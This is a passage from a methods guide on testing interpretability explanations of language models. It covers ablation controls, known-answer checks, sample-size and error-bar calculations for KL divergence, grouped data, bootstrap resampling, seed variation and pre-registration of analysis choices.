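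To find the direction, Eftekharizadeh ran each question twice, with the expert naming one wrong option, X, and then another, X′, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Eftekharizadeh then estimated each option's contribution, β, from many such differences. The direction for a new question is β(X′) − β(X), scaled to length 1. These estimates explained 94% to 97% of the variation in the differences on unseen questions, so the cue was easy to read from the activations.

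The next step was to edit the activations along this direction, either erasing the component that lies along it or replacing that component with its value under the other cue. The size of the effect is

Δ = ((p* − p) · u) / ((p′ − p) · u)

where p is the model's next-token distribution just before it explains its answer, p* is the distribution after the edit, p′ is the distribution when the expert really names the other option, and u is the change in log-probabilities between the two cues. A Δ of 1 means that the edit did as much as changing the cue.

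Two control directions went through the same edits. One was a random direction with the same overall statistics (the covariance) as the activations. The other came from repeating the whole fitting procedure after scrambling which option belonged to which question. Before opening the test data, Eftekharizadeh fixed the following rule, with θ for the effect of the cue direction and θ₀ for the effect of a control:

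- The 95% interval for θ must exclude zero.
- Gate A: the upper end of the 95% interval for R = |θ₀| / |θ| must be below 0.50.
- Gate B: the 95% interval for θ₀ must lie between −0.10 and 0.10.

Gate A limits how much of the effect a control can reproduce. The limit applies to the upper end of the interval, so an explanation passes only if the data rule out a control effect above the limit, as in two one-sided tests. Each model had 12 comparisons, one for each combination of two edits, two controls and three random seeds for generating the controls.

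| Model | Clearest effect of the cue direction | Gate A passes | Gate B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00012 (replacing) | 2 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0028 (erasing) | 1 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00047 (replacing) | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Llama-3.2-3B had the largest effect, but the scrambled-label direction reproduced 61% to 76% of it, far too much to pass Gate A. Most of the apparent effect therefore did not depend on having the right labels. The effect was clearly greater than that of the random direction with all three seeds, so a study with only that control would have reported a success.

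Most of the effect may still be related to the cue. The scrambled direction is a combination of differences between activations under different cues, and the options account for about 95% of the variation in those differences, so the direction probably represents a mix of other option changes. If so, the control tests whether the effect is specific to the pair X and X′, which is stricter than testing whether the cue matters at all. Eftekharizadeh accepts that the comparison does not isolate the cue's identity, and concludes from the failure only that this experiment did not establish an influence.

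Control edits also have to be similar in size to the edits they are compared with. Using directions of length 1 does not guarantee this, because activations have larger components along some directions than others. When directions were erased in Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled-label edits were typically 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the cue edits, so that comparison was fair.

The fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, satisfied the rule when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component, with all six replacement comparisons passing both gates. However, the scrambled-label edits were only about 0.37 times the size of the cue edits, and the random edits about 0.08 times. A larger edit will often have a larger effect whatever its direction represents. If effects grow in proportion to size, a measured R of 0.2 against the scrambled control would become 0.54 with edits of equal size, and the model would fail Gate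 A. Eftekharizadeh reported this problem but kept the pass, because the rule did not limit differences in edit size. A replication could add a limit, for example by requiring the control's edit to be 0.8 to 1.25 times as large as the cue edit, or could rescale the edits to match.

Gate B's limit of 0.10 was also too loose. It was about 36 times the largest cue effect in the study, so a control could have had a far larger effect than the one being tested and still passed. Eftekharizadeh also did not specify how to combine results from the three seeds, so it was unclear what one or two Gate A passes out of 12 would mean.

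A patching experiment in the same study gives a simpler example of why controls matter. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run in which the model answered the question into the run in which it explained the answer, and this moved the output by 0.194. Copying activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of the cue. Without this control, the first result would have looked like evidence that the explanation uses information about the cue.

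### Checking that the test can fail and can pass

Besides using controls to test the explanation, researchers have to check that the test itself works. The simplest way is to run it on cases where the correct result is already known, including some that should pass and some that should fail.

McCann's decoy, the bracket model with a damaged depth output, was a case that should fail. On 100,000 samples, its KL divergence was 977 times the real model's, but a flaw that large would be obvious without a threshold. Decoys with smaller and smaller flaws would show the smallest flaw the test can detect.

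The decoy also scored 0.357 on P, the threshold on differences in weights. McCann's four genuine replications scored between 0.264 and 0.298, so on this measure a broken copy of the original looked only slightly worse than separately trained models that did the task well. A model can fail P, but McCann never showed that a successful replication could pass it.

Because the decoy gives wrong outputs, it is also of little use for checking thresholds meant to catch a wrong mechanism. Checking those requires a decoy that behaves correctly but is paired with a wrong explanation. A researcher could make one by swapping the labels of two attention heads, for example. If a test gives the same score before and after the swap, it does not test the labels.

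Compiled models are useful as cases that should pass, because their circuits are known in advance. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, both compiled circuits passed the independence and minimality tests, so a good circuit can pass them. The equivalence test, however, would fail a perfect circuit, because the circuit ties with its model on every prompt and so has a win rate of 0%. The paper did not apply this test to the compiled circuits and recorded a pass because they match their models by design. Counting each tie as half a win would fix the problem.

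*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* used ten small models built around known circuits to check whether KL divergence identifies the better circuit. It altered each known circuit without changing its size and compared the two versions. In one model, with zero ablation, KL divergence gave the worse circuit the better score in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, the worse circuit agreed with the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the circuit it was compared with. When the ablation used activations from other prompts, the error rate was 1%. A team that ran this check before setting its threshold would know not to use zero ablation for that model.

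The design of a study can also guarantee a pass, as it did for P, C and Pr on McCann's original seed. One way to find such cases is to run the whole procedure on a nonsense explanation, using shuffled labels or an untrained model. If that explanation passes, meeting the threshold should not count as evidence.

The plan should also specify what happens when a known-answer check fails. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) included a pre-registered test of whether a model holds an intermediate result at the last token of a prompt. The known-answer check for that test did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The paper therefore reported the test as unscorable rather than failed. This was right, because when a measurement can't detect something known to be present, its failure to detect something else is not evidence that the other thing is absent.

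A second run through the same code is a poor substitute for these checks. Xu and Chen planted six known defects in an evaluation pipeline, one at a time, and repeated each evaluation on new data. The replication reproduced the distorted result in 9 of the 20 cases they could judge. They also described a real error in an earlier project, whose software had been sending the model the correct answers along with the questions. The project's gain replicated on new data because every call contained the same error. Inspecting the inputs, counting the tokens sent to the model, and comparing with trivial baselines exposed it.

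## Choosing the sample size and estimating the error

A test that can both pass and fail may still give the wrong result by chance, because researchers run it on a sample of inputs and another sample would give a slightly different score. Before comparing a score with a threshold, they need to know how much scores are likely to vary between samples and how many inputs would make that variation small enough.

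### The standard error of a mean KL

Suppose a researcher measures the KL divergence between a model and a spec on n independently chosen inputs, and the individual values have a variance of σ². The variances of independent values add up, so the sum of the n values has a variance of nσ². Dividing the sum by n gives the average and divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the sample average and the true average:

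SE = σ / √n

Researchers estimate σ from the sample's standard deviation. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, so halving it takes four times as many.

The central limit theorem describes the shape of the error. If n is large enough, the average of n independent values from the same distribution approximately follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). This holds whatever the distribution of the individual values, as long as their variance is finite. In 95% of samples, the true average is therefore less than 1.645 standard errors above the sample average. A KL threshold is an upper limit, so the decision rule can be

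sample average + 1.645 × SE < threshold

Suppose the threshold is 0.0001 nats, the sample average is 0.00008 and the standard deviation is 0.005. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.00005 and the upper confidence bound is 0.00016, so the explanation fails. With a million inputs, the standard error is 0.000005 and the bound is 0.000088, so it passes.

KL values are often very uneven, so their standard deviation can be 50 times their average. For example, if one value in 2,500 is 0.25 nats and the rest are close to zero, the average is 0.0001 nats and the standard deviation is 0.005 nats.

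### How many samples to plan for

Power is the probability that an explanation passes when its true score is good enough. To get 80% power, the researcher needs the sample average to be low enough in 80% of samples. In 80% of samples, it is less than 0.84 standard errors above the true average. The explanation therefore passes often enough if

true average + 0.84 × SE ≤ threshold − 1.645 × SE

Substituting σ/√n for SE and solving for n gives the planning formula:

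n = ((z for confidence + z for power) × σ / distance from threshold)²

Here the two z values are 1.645 and 0.84. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same kind of formula for the difference between two language models' test scores. In one example, detecting a 3-percentage-point difference takes about 969 questions. A strict KL threshold requires far more samples, as the table shows for a threshold of 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.005.

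| True KL (nats) | Independent samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 24,000 |
| 0.00005 | 62,000 |
| 0.00008 | 390,000 |
| 0.00009 | 1.5 million |
| 0.000095 | 6.2 million |

Nobody knows the true value in advance, so the researcher has to decide which true value should pass reliably. If the researcher chooses 0.00008 and collects 390,000 samples, an explanation with a true value of 0.000095 will pass only about 15% of the time, even though it meets the threshold. The researcher could instead collect 6.2 million samples or set a looser threshold.

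The standard deviation σ has to be estimated from pilot data that are not used to decide whether the replication passes. An error in this estimate can greatly change the required sample size n, because doubling σ quadruples n.

Some ways of reducing the error take less computation than adding inputs. Miller recommends scoring a multiple-choice question by the probability the model gives to the right answer, instead of checking one randomly sampled answer. When questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, this cuts the variance by two-thirds. A KL divergence computed over the whole next-token distribution already avoids this sampling noise. Longer texts have too many possible continuations to sum over, so researchers sample texts and compare the probabilities that the two models give them. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the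 variance of this method by replacing the sampled comparison at each step with its average over all possible next tokens.

When a decision rule compares two scores, such as a circuit's and a control's, running both on the same prompts usually helps. The researcher subtracts one score from the other on each prompt and computes the standard error of the differences. As Miller points out, this equals

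SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If both standard errors are 0.010 and r is 0.8 (invented figures), the standard error of the difference is 0.006, compared with 0.014 for separate sets of prompts. The gain comes from prompts that are hard for both circuits. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller. If r were negative, pairing would increase the error.

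### Values that come in groups

The formulas above assume independent values, but tokens from the same sequence are related. If the bracket model misjudges the depth at one position, it may well misjudge the next. Suppose each sequence supplies m values and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the overall average is then larger than for independent values by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

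design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The 1 comes from each value's own variance, and the (m − 1)ρ comes from its correlation with the other m − 1 values in its sequence.

A 60-token string in the bracket task supplies 180 values, because the model has three outputs at each position. If the correlation ρ within a sequence is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 179 × 0.1 = 18.9, so ten million values are equivalent to only about 530,000 independent ones. The true standard error is 4.3 times what a researcher would calculate by treating all the values as independent. At this correlation, 180 values from one sequence are equivalent to 9.5 independent ones and a thousand would be equivalent to only 9.9, so reducing the error much requires more sequences rather than longer ones.

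Miller gives a standard error that takes the groups into account without requiring an estimate of ρ:

SE = (1/N) × √(sum over sequences of (sum of (k − k̄) within the sequence)²)

N is the total number of values, k is a single value and k̄ is the overall average. The deviations within a sequence are added before squaring, so they partly cancel out if they are unrelated, but increase the error if they tend to have the same sign. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, this standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the questions gave about as much precision as a ninth as many independent questions would. The ratio was 1.88 on a maths test that repeats each question in several languages, but only 1.10 on another reading test.

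Prompts that share a template also form a group, and this grouping matters more for circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two sets, with considerable overlap between circuits in the same set and almost no shared connections between circuits from different sets. A circuit's score on one prompt is therefore likely to predict its scores on other prompts with the same template well, and its scores on the remaining prompts poorly. If scores within a template have a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 prompts from 15 templates provide about as much information as 150 independent prompts. At a correlation of 0.74, they provide about as much as 20.

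The higher figure comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), which studied a maths benchmark that generates many variants of each problem template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each draw used ten variants from each of ten templates. Software tasks from the same code repository had a correlation of only about 0.04, so a correlation measured on one task can be far off for another.

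Qiu also tested whether pilot data could predict these effects. A pilot on 15 other questions predicted that using ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured figure was 3.52. The simple design effect predicted only 2.77 because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The draws with one problem per template used a large share of those available, which made their scores unusually stable. For the same reason, the choice of templates adds no error when a claim covers exactly 15 templates and the replication uses them all, but it adds a great deal when the claim is about indirect object identification in general.

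### Rare large errors

A spec may match its model almost perfectly on most inputs and fail badly on a rare kind. Suppose the divergence is 5 nats on one input in 100,000. These inputs add 0.00005 nats to the average, half of a 0.0001 threshold. The probability that a sample of 10,000 inputs contains none of them is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%. The estimate is then 0.00005 nats too low, and the standard error does not account for the missing inputs because it is computed from the same sample. In the other 10% of samples, a single such input adds 0.0005 nats to the average, five times the threshold, and the explanation fails.

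These inputs also raise the true standard deviation from 0.005 to about 0.017, which increases the number of samples needed for a true value of 0.00008 from 390,000 to 4.3 million. A pilot of 10,000 would usually miss these inputs, and a sample size based on it would then be 11 times too small.

If none of n independent inputs shows a certain kind of error, the true rate of that error is below 3/n with 95% confidence. After 10,000 inputs with no 5-nat errors, such errors could still occur at a rate of 3 in 10,000 and add 0.0015 nats to the mean KL divergence, which is 15 times the threshold. Limiting their contribution to half the threshold takes 300,000 inputs with no such errors. This limit covers only errors of up to 5 nats, and KL divergence has no upper limit.

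The usual confidence interval is still unreliable when a sample contains a few rare errors. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) simulated an event with a probability of one in a million and took five million samples, enough for five events on average. The normal-approximation 95% interval contained the true probability only about 87% of the time. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, contained it 96% of the time.

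If researchers have some idea where the errors lie, they can sample those inputs more heavily. McCann's model, for example, has trouble near the boundaries between depths. Suppose such positions make up 1% of inputs but half of the sample. To correct for this oversampling, the researcher multiplies the average error at these positions by 0.01 and the average error on the rest by 0.99, then adds the two. This method doesn't help with kinds of error that nobody suspects, but a search for the worst inputs, like the one by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, may reveal some of those.

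Normalised faithfulness scores can be extreme just because the effect in the denominator is close to zero. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, one prompt's score was about 20 away from the ideal value of 1, while most prompts with the same template scored close to 1. If 99 prompts are off by 0.1 and one is off by 20, the average distance from 1 is 0.3, with a standard error of 0.2. Because one prompt largely determines that result, the researcher needs a rule for such prompts before seeing how they affect it.

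### Error bars from small samples

Error bars based on the central limit theorem are approximate for any finite sample, and in small samples they are usually too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured this in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* by simulating tests on which every answer is right or wrong. They generated 80,000 datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions from known accuracies and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Adjusting the standard error for groups did not solve the problem in small datasets.

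The usual interval fails most clearly when scores are close to 0% or 100%. If a circuit gives the same top answer as the model on all of 50 prompts, the standard deviation is zero and the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%. A simple Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, gives almost the same range. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these for independent right-or-wrong scores. An older "exact" method, Clopper-Pearson, is safe but wider than necessary. For small grouped datasets, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage. Bowyer and colleagues give no sample size above which the usual interval becomes safe, because that size depends on the data.

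These alternatives suit measures such as top-answer agreement. They do not apply directly to KL divergence, which can take any positive value, and its skew makes the problem worse. The spec in the earlier example has a divergence of 0.25 nats on one input in 2,500 and zero on the rest. Its true average is exactly 0.0001, so a rule with 95% confidence should pass it at most 5% of the time.

| Inputs | Large values expected | Actual chance of passing |
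|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 40 | 6% |

More than a third of samples of 2,500 inputs contain no large value. In those samples, the average and the standard error are both zero, so the spec passes with apparent certainty. The total number of inputs matters less here than the number of large values among them, so a replication should report how many values make up most of the average. The error bar is unreliable when that number is as small as four.

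### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the error in a score by resampling the data. The computer draws n values at random from the original sample of n, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores forms a 95% confidence interval.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average because a formula gives the standard error directly. It is more useful for scores whose standard error has no simple formula, such as the 99th percentile of the KL, a ratio of two averages or a rank correlation. It does not solve the problem of small samples, for which its intervals were also too narrow in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues.

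The resampling has to keep related values together. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) changed language models' activations to see how this affected harmful tool use. They resampled whole families of related scenarios, including all translations and repeated answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. In the bracket task, the unit would be the sequence, because resampling single tokens would wrongly treat them as independent.

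Estimating the error by resampling whole groups works badly when there are few of them. In Qiu's maths benchmark, 95% intervals from resampling templates contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. With two code repositories, the intervals contained it 53% of the time, and with one they never did, because every resample was the same repository. Ordinary intervals widened by the square root of a design effect from pilot data contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time for the grouped maths samples. A replication limited to a few templates can therefore get a better error estimate from earlier data on other templates than from its own data.

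The bootstrap also cannot produce an error that is absent from the sample, so if none of the 10,000 inputs has a 5-nat error, no resample will contain one. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) tested the bootstrap on events with a probability of around one in 100,000. It worked well when extreme inputs were very unlikely, but when they were more common, its intervals were badly wrong with fewer than ten million samples.

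Interpretability researchers often use far smaller samples. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) patched activations between 100 pairs of images in each setting and reported the average probability of a target answer with 95% bootstrap intervals. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most about 0.5 and the standard error with 100 pairs is at most about 0.05. That is precise enough to show that patching switches the model from one answer to another, which was their question, but far too imprecise to test a threshold of 0.0001.

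A replication can resample only the data used for evaluation or also repeat the search for the circuit on each resample. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated the search on 100 resampled datasets. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of their combined connections. One cause is that a connection's importance varies between prompts. When importance was measured exactly in GPT-2 small, its standard deviation was often about half its average, so estimating the average to within 5% takes around 100 prompts. With a fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so the same precision takes more than 400 prompts.

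Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 80% overlap as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Oddly, circuits from newly generated datasets overlapped by 79%, more than those from resampled data. The bootstrap may exaggerate the instability, since a small change in scores can add a connection to the circuit or remove one. This variation matters only if replicators search for the circuit again. If they test a circuit fixed in advance, resampling the evaluation data is enough to estimate the error.

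### McCann's ten million samples

McCann planned to measure B on a hundred million samples but used ten million, and wrote that the resulting error is "well under 5%" of the reported value. Cutting the sample to a tenth multiplies the standard error by √10, or about 3.2. Whether the error is still below 5% depends on the standard deviation and on how strongly the values are related, neither of which McCann reports.

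Another result in the paper allows a rough check of McCann's claim. For the comparison with the decoy, McCann measured B for the same model on 100,000 samples and got 0.000232, a third more than the 0.000174 from ten million. The standard error should be ten times as large at 100,000 samples as at ten million. If it was 5% at ten million, it was 50% at 100,000, and a gap of 33% would be unsurprising. If it was 1% at ten million, it was 10% at 100,000, and the gap is more than three standard errors, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. So if chance explains the gap, the error at ten million was probably around 2% or more, which is compatible with McCann's claim but not with an error far below 5%.

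However, the gap may come entirely from a difference in inputs. B was far lower on the "comp" set, which contains deep nests of a single bracket type, than on training-like or long strings. The overall 0.000174 is consistent with about 31% of the values coming from the comp set, and the same share reproduces the overall scores of the other four seeds. The figure from 100,000 samples is within 5% of the score on training-like strings alone. If that smaller run left out the comp set, the different mix of inputs explains the gap, and the two figures can't be used to estimate the sampling error.

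It is also unclear what McCann counted as a sample. The definition of B averages over samples, positions and outputs, which suggests that a sample is a whole sequence. But the justification for the threshold refers to a test size of 10,000 sequences per evaluation. A training sequence has 32 tokens on average and supplies 96 values. The table shows how much the choice of unit matters, assuming a standard deviation of 0.005 and a correlation of 0.1 within sequences (both invented).

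| Size of the test | Equivalent independent values | Standard error, relative to 0.000174 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten million sequences | 91 million | 0.3% |
| Ten million values | 950,000 | 2.9% |
| 10,000 sequences | 91,000 | 9.5% |

McCann's claim would hold in the first two cases and fail in the third, though even a 9.5% error could not plausibly explain a 74% miss. If the samples were whole sequences, the error at 100,000 samples would be about 3%, and the gap between the two runs could hardly be due to chance. Reporting either the average KL for each sequence or a standard error with its unit would settle these questions.

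### Seeds and models

More inputs reduce only the error that comes from the choice of inputs. If the claim is about a kind of model rather than one trained network, the choice of network adds an error of its own. With S seeds and n independent inputs for each, the variance of the overall average is

σ²(seeds)/S + σ²(inputs)/(S × n)

Increasing n shrinks the second term and leaves the first unchanged.

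The B scores of McCann's five seeds average 0.000268, with a standard deviation of 0.000113. Under the middle assumption in the table above, the sampling error for seed 0 was about 0.000005, less than a twentieth of the spread between seeds. The standard error of the five-seed average is 0.000113/√5, or 0.00005, and almost all of it comes from variation between seeds. Using a hundred million samples per seed would therefore make almost no difference. Reducing the number to 100,000 would raise the error to about 0.000055, but the computing time saved could go towards training more seeds, and using twenty seeds would halve the error.

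Few seeds also require a wider margin, because the standard deviation is itself uncertain. For a one-sided 95% limit, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.13 with five seeds, 2.92 with three and 6.31 with two. With a single seed, the data give no estimate of the spread. McCann's seeds may understate the spread, because the other four models took their input and output weights from seed 0.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) describes a similar problem in studies that use a language model to grade text. The usual standard errors ignore the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions. In two applications, they were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that accounted for these choices. In data from a large public comparison of chatbots, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as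 the sample grew, because they narrowed around an estimate specific to one set of choices.

A threshold test with ten million inputs on seed 0 can measure precisely how well a spec matches that seed, but it provides almost no evidence about seed 5 or a larger model. The researcher should therefore use the planning formula to set the number of inputs only when the claim concerns one network. For a claim about an architecture, the researcher should use the formula to set the number of seeds, with the spread between seeds as σ. For a claim about language models in general, the sampling unit is the model, and models from the same family form a group, just as tokens from the same sequence do.

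## Fixing the analysis choices before the run

A sample-size calculation assumes that the metric, the threshold and the unit of sampling are fixed. If researchers can still change them after seeing a score, the error bar covers only part of the uncertainty. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows that the remaining uncertainty can be large, using an experiment on anchoring, the human tendency to let a number mentioned earlier pull a later estimate towards it. Vaccaro crossed nine language models with different system prompts, numbers, questions and rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. In some versions the models' estimates moved away from the number, and in others they moved towards it more than people's estimates usually do. Part of this spread reflects real differences between models and questions, but a paper that reported only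 a few versions could have supported almost any conclusion.

### What the record must contain

Vaccaro's template for a pre-registration has fields for the exact model version, the full wording of the prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test, the decision rule and the grounds for excluding responses. It is meant for behavioural experiments, so it has no fields for ablations or controls. The table below adds these fields, using a hypothetical plan for retesting the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small.

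| Choice | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The 26 published heads are enough to reproduce the model's predictions on this task |
| Kind of replication | Same model, new sentences |
| Data | Development on the 15 original templates; test on 40 new templates with 50 sentences each |
| Metric | KL(model ‖ circuit) over the full vocabulary at the last position, averaged over sentences |
| Ablation | Replace heads outside the circuit, at every position, with their averages over 1,000 sentences with three unrelated names; leave feed-forward blocks running |
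| Controls | 100 random sets of 26 heads; the circuit must beat at least 96 |
| Threshold | 0.02 nats, which limits the average shift in any probability to 10 percentage points |
| Error estimate | 90% confidence interval, with sentences grouped by template |
| Exclusions | Sentences on which the full model prefers the wrong name; report how many |
| Stopping rule | Run all 2,000 test sentences once |
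| Meaning of each outcome | Interval below 0.02 and a win over the controls: replicated on new sentences. Interval above 0.02, or no win over the controls: not replicated. Anything else: unresolved |

The exclusion rule depends only on the full model, so nobody can drop a sentence because the circuit did badly on it. The stopping rule matters because every extra look at the data is another chance to pass. An explanation whose true score is exactly at the threshold should pass 5% of the time. If researchers check after each of five equal batches and stop at the first pass, it will pass more than 10% of the time.

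The last row needs a category for inconclusive results, because without one readers may mistake a weak test for a refutation. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a replication of a model that predicts a robot's movements, labeled one of its comparisons "cannot be settled at this budget". *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines automatic scoring of interpretability explanations, reported one outcome as "not shown" and added that the scorer could not resolve the difference with so few samples.

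Researchers usually do some trial runs before writing a plan. Vaccaro asks them to disclose how many prompts and models they tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts is legitimate, but the one used may have been chosen because it happened to give the expected result. A plan can also include different steps for different pilot results, if these are set in advance. One of Vaccaro's examples gives the model more context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and uses harder questions if it is above 90%. Similarly, a circuit replication could add templates if pilot results vary widely between them.

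### Development, selection and test data

A researcher who adjusts a circuit until it scores well has fitted it to the data. Dividing the data into three parts keeps this fitting from affecting the verdict. Researchers find candidate explanations on the development data, choose between them on the selection data (often called the validation set), and apply the decision rule once to the test data.

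Suppose a team has 20 candidate circuits, each with a true faithfulness of 0.78, and the threshold is 0.80. With a standard error of 0.02, each circuit has a 16% chance of passing by luck. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 97%. Scores on the same prompts are usually correlated, which lowers that figure, but the highest of the 20 scores will still overstate that circuit's true faithfulness. If the team retests that circuit on fresh data, its chance of passing is again 16%.

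Bayat Makou and colleagues divided the 1,500 sequences in each condition into 1,050 for training, 225 for validation and 225 for testing. They chose ACDC's threshold using a control condition that mixed words of all frequencies, to avoid tuning it to any of the frequency bands they were comparing. When they tried the next higher or lower threshold, the size of the circuits changed two- to threefold, but how well they transferred between bands changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

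A random split suited that task because each sequence was its own random string of words. When sentences are built from templates, all the sentences from one template should go into the same part. Otherwise the test sentences will be near-copies of the development sentences.

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) looked for rules to decide when a language model should stop reasoning early. It set three levels of strictness in advance and held back the test data and two entire models until the rules were final. No rule met the strictest level, and the paper reported that as a finding instead of relaxing the requirement.

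Prompts can serve as test data only once. If a circuit fails and the team changes the ablation and retests it on the same prompts, those prompts have become selection data. The same applies to a famous circuit's published prompts, because other researchers have already used them to refine their methods.

### Dated records and deviations

Most of these studies keep their plans in git, a system that stores successive versions of a project's files. Each saved version, or commit, has a date and an identifier calculated from its contents. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' arithmetic, committed a document for each model before computing any result on the held-out data. Each document listed the data split, the layers to test, and six predictions, each with a numerical pass mark. The study reported the predictions that failed as well as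 those that passed.

Commit dates are good evidence that a rule was written before the first result, but weaker evidence that it was chosen without knowledge of any results. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) makes this point about its own record, which lists when each rule was committed and when the first result appeared. In one case the gap was 12 minutes, because the code was ready and only the rule remained to be written. But the dates cannot rule out an unrecorded trial run the day before. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* reports gaps as short as two minutes, and a rewrite of its repository's history changed the identifiers of two commits that it cites.

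An outside registry such as OSF, which Vaccaro recommends, prevents researchers from quietly rewriting their plan, but it cannot detect earlier runs either. Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to disclose their pilots and attest that data collection has not begun. A dishonest researcher could still hide an earlier run, but would have to lie about it rather than just leave it out.

Vaccaro argues that low cost is the reason to pre-register an experiment, because it makes trying many versions easy and the failed ones leave no trace. Publishing the code does not solve this, since the published code usually covers only the version that worked. Some economists have argued that pre-registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, but Vaccaro's argument seems right for tests of a finished circuit in a small model, which take little compute to repeat with different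 settings. Finding circuits can take enough compute to discourage trying many versions. The extraction pipeline of Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, took about 736 GPU-hours.

Plans also go wrong for ordinary reasons. Xu and Chen logged each deviation from their plan with its date, its reason, the rule it affected and the outputs they had seen by then. The record of outputs is the most useful part, because a change made before anyone saw a score cannot have been a response to it. When an automatic check halted one run, they waived the stopping rule for that stage, let the check record its failures, and disclosed the waiver. Similar entries would make McCann's changes of metric and prediction method much easier to judge.

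Labeling each analysis also helps, because readers can then give an unplanned result less weight without ignoring it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* labels every result as pre-registered, exploratory, from a pilot, or from an unplanned analysis whose interpretation rule was set before its result was known.

### How method changes a faithfulness score

If these choices are left open, the same circuit can get very different scores. The indirect-object circuit scored 87% on one measure. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders measured it in several other reasonable ways, and some of the scores were above 100% while others were below 0%.

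They identify six choices that define an ablation:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate a component's whole output or only particular connections
- what to put in place of the original activation
- which token positions to change
- whether to damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to act on the circuit or on everything outside it

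Seven earlier studies each used a different combination of ablation choices. On the indirect-object task, ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score considerably. Ablating every position, instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions, lowered the score, and so did using activations from individual altered prompts instead of averages. The version closest to the published hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

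Even the order of averaging and dividing can change the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging each pair before dividing gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 138%. The original study averaged first. The other order gave much higher scores, and a few individual prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

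Some of these choices change what is being tested as well as the score. In one of the paper's examples, a small compiled model computes the proportion of letters so far that are x. One of its connections carries only information about the letters' positions. Substituting activations from another string leaves this information intact, so the connection appears unnecessary. Substituting zeros destroys it, and the model fails. Both results are correct, because working out the position is part of the task only when zeros are substituted. When the ablation used in the search matched the one that defined the correct circuit, all three search methods compared recovered the circuit perfectly.

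The paper recommends that an ablation match the form of the claim. If the explanation is a set of connections, the test should keep only those connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the common alternative, which keeps every outgoing connection from the circuit's components, raised circuit accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

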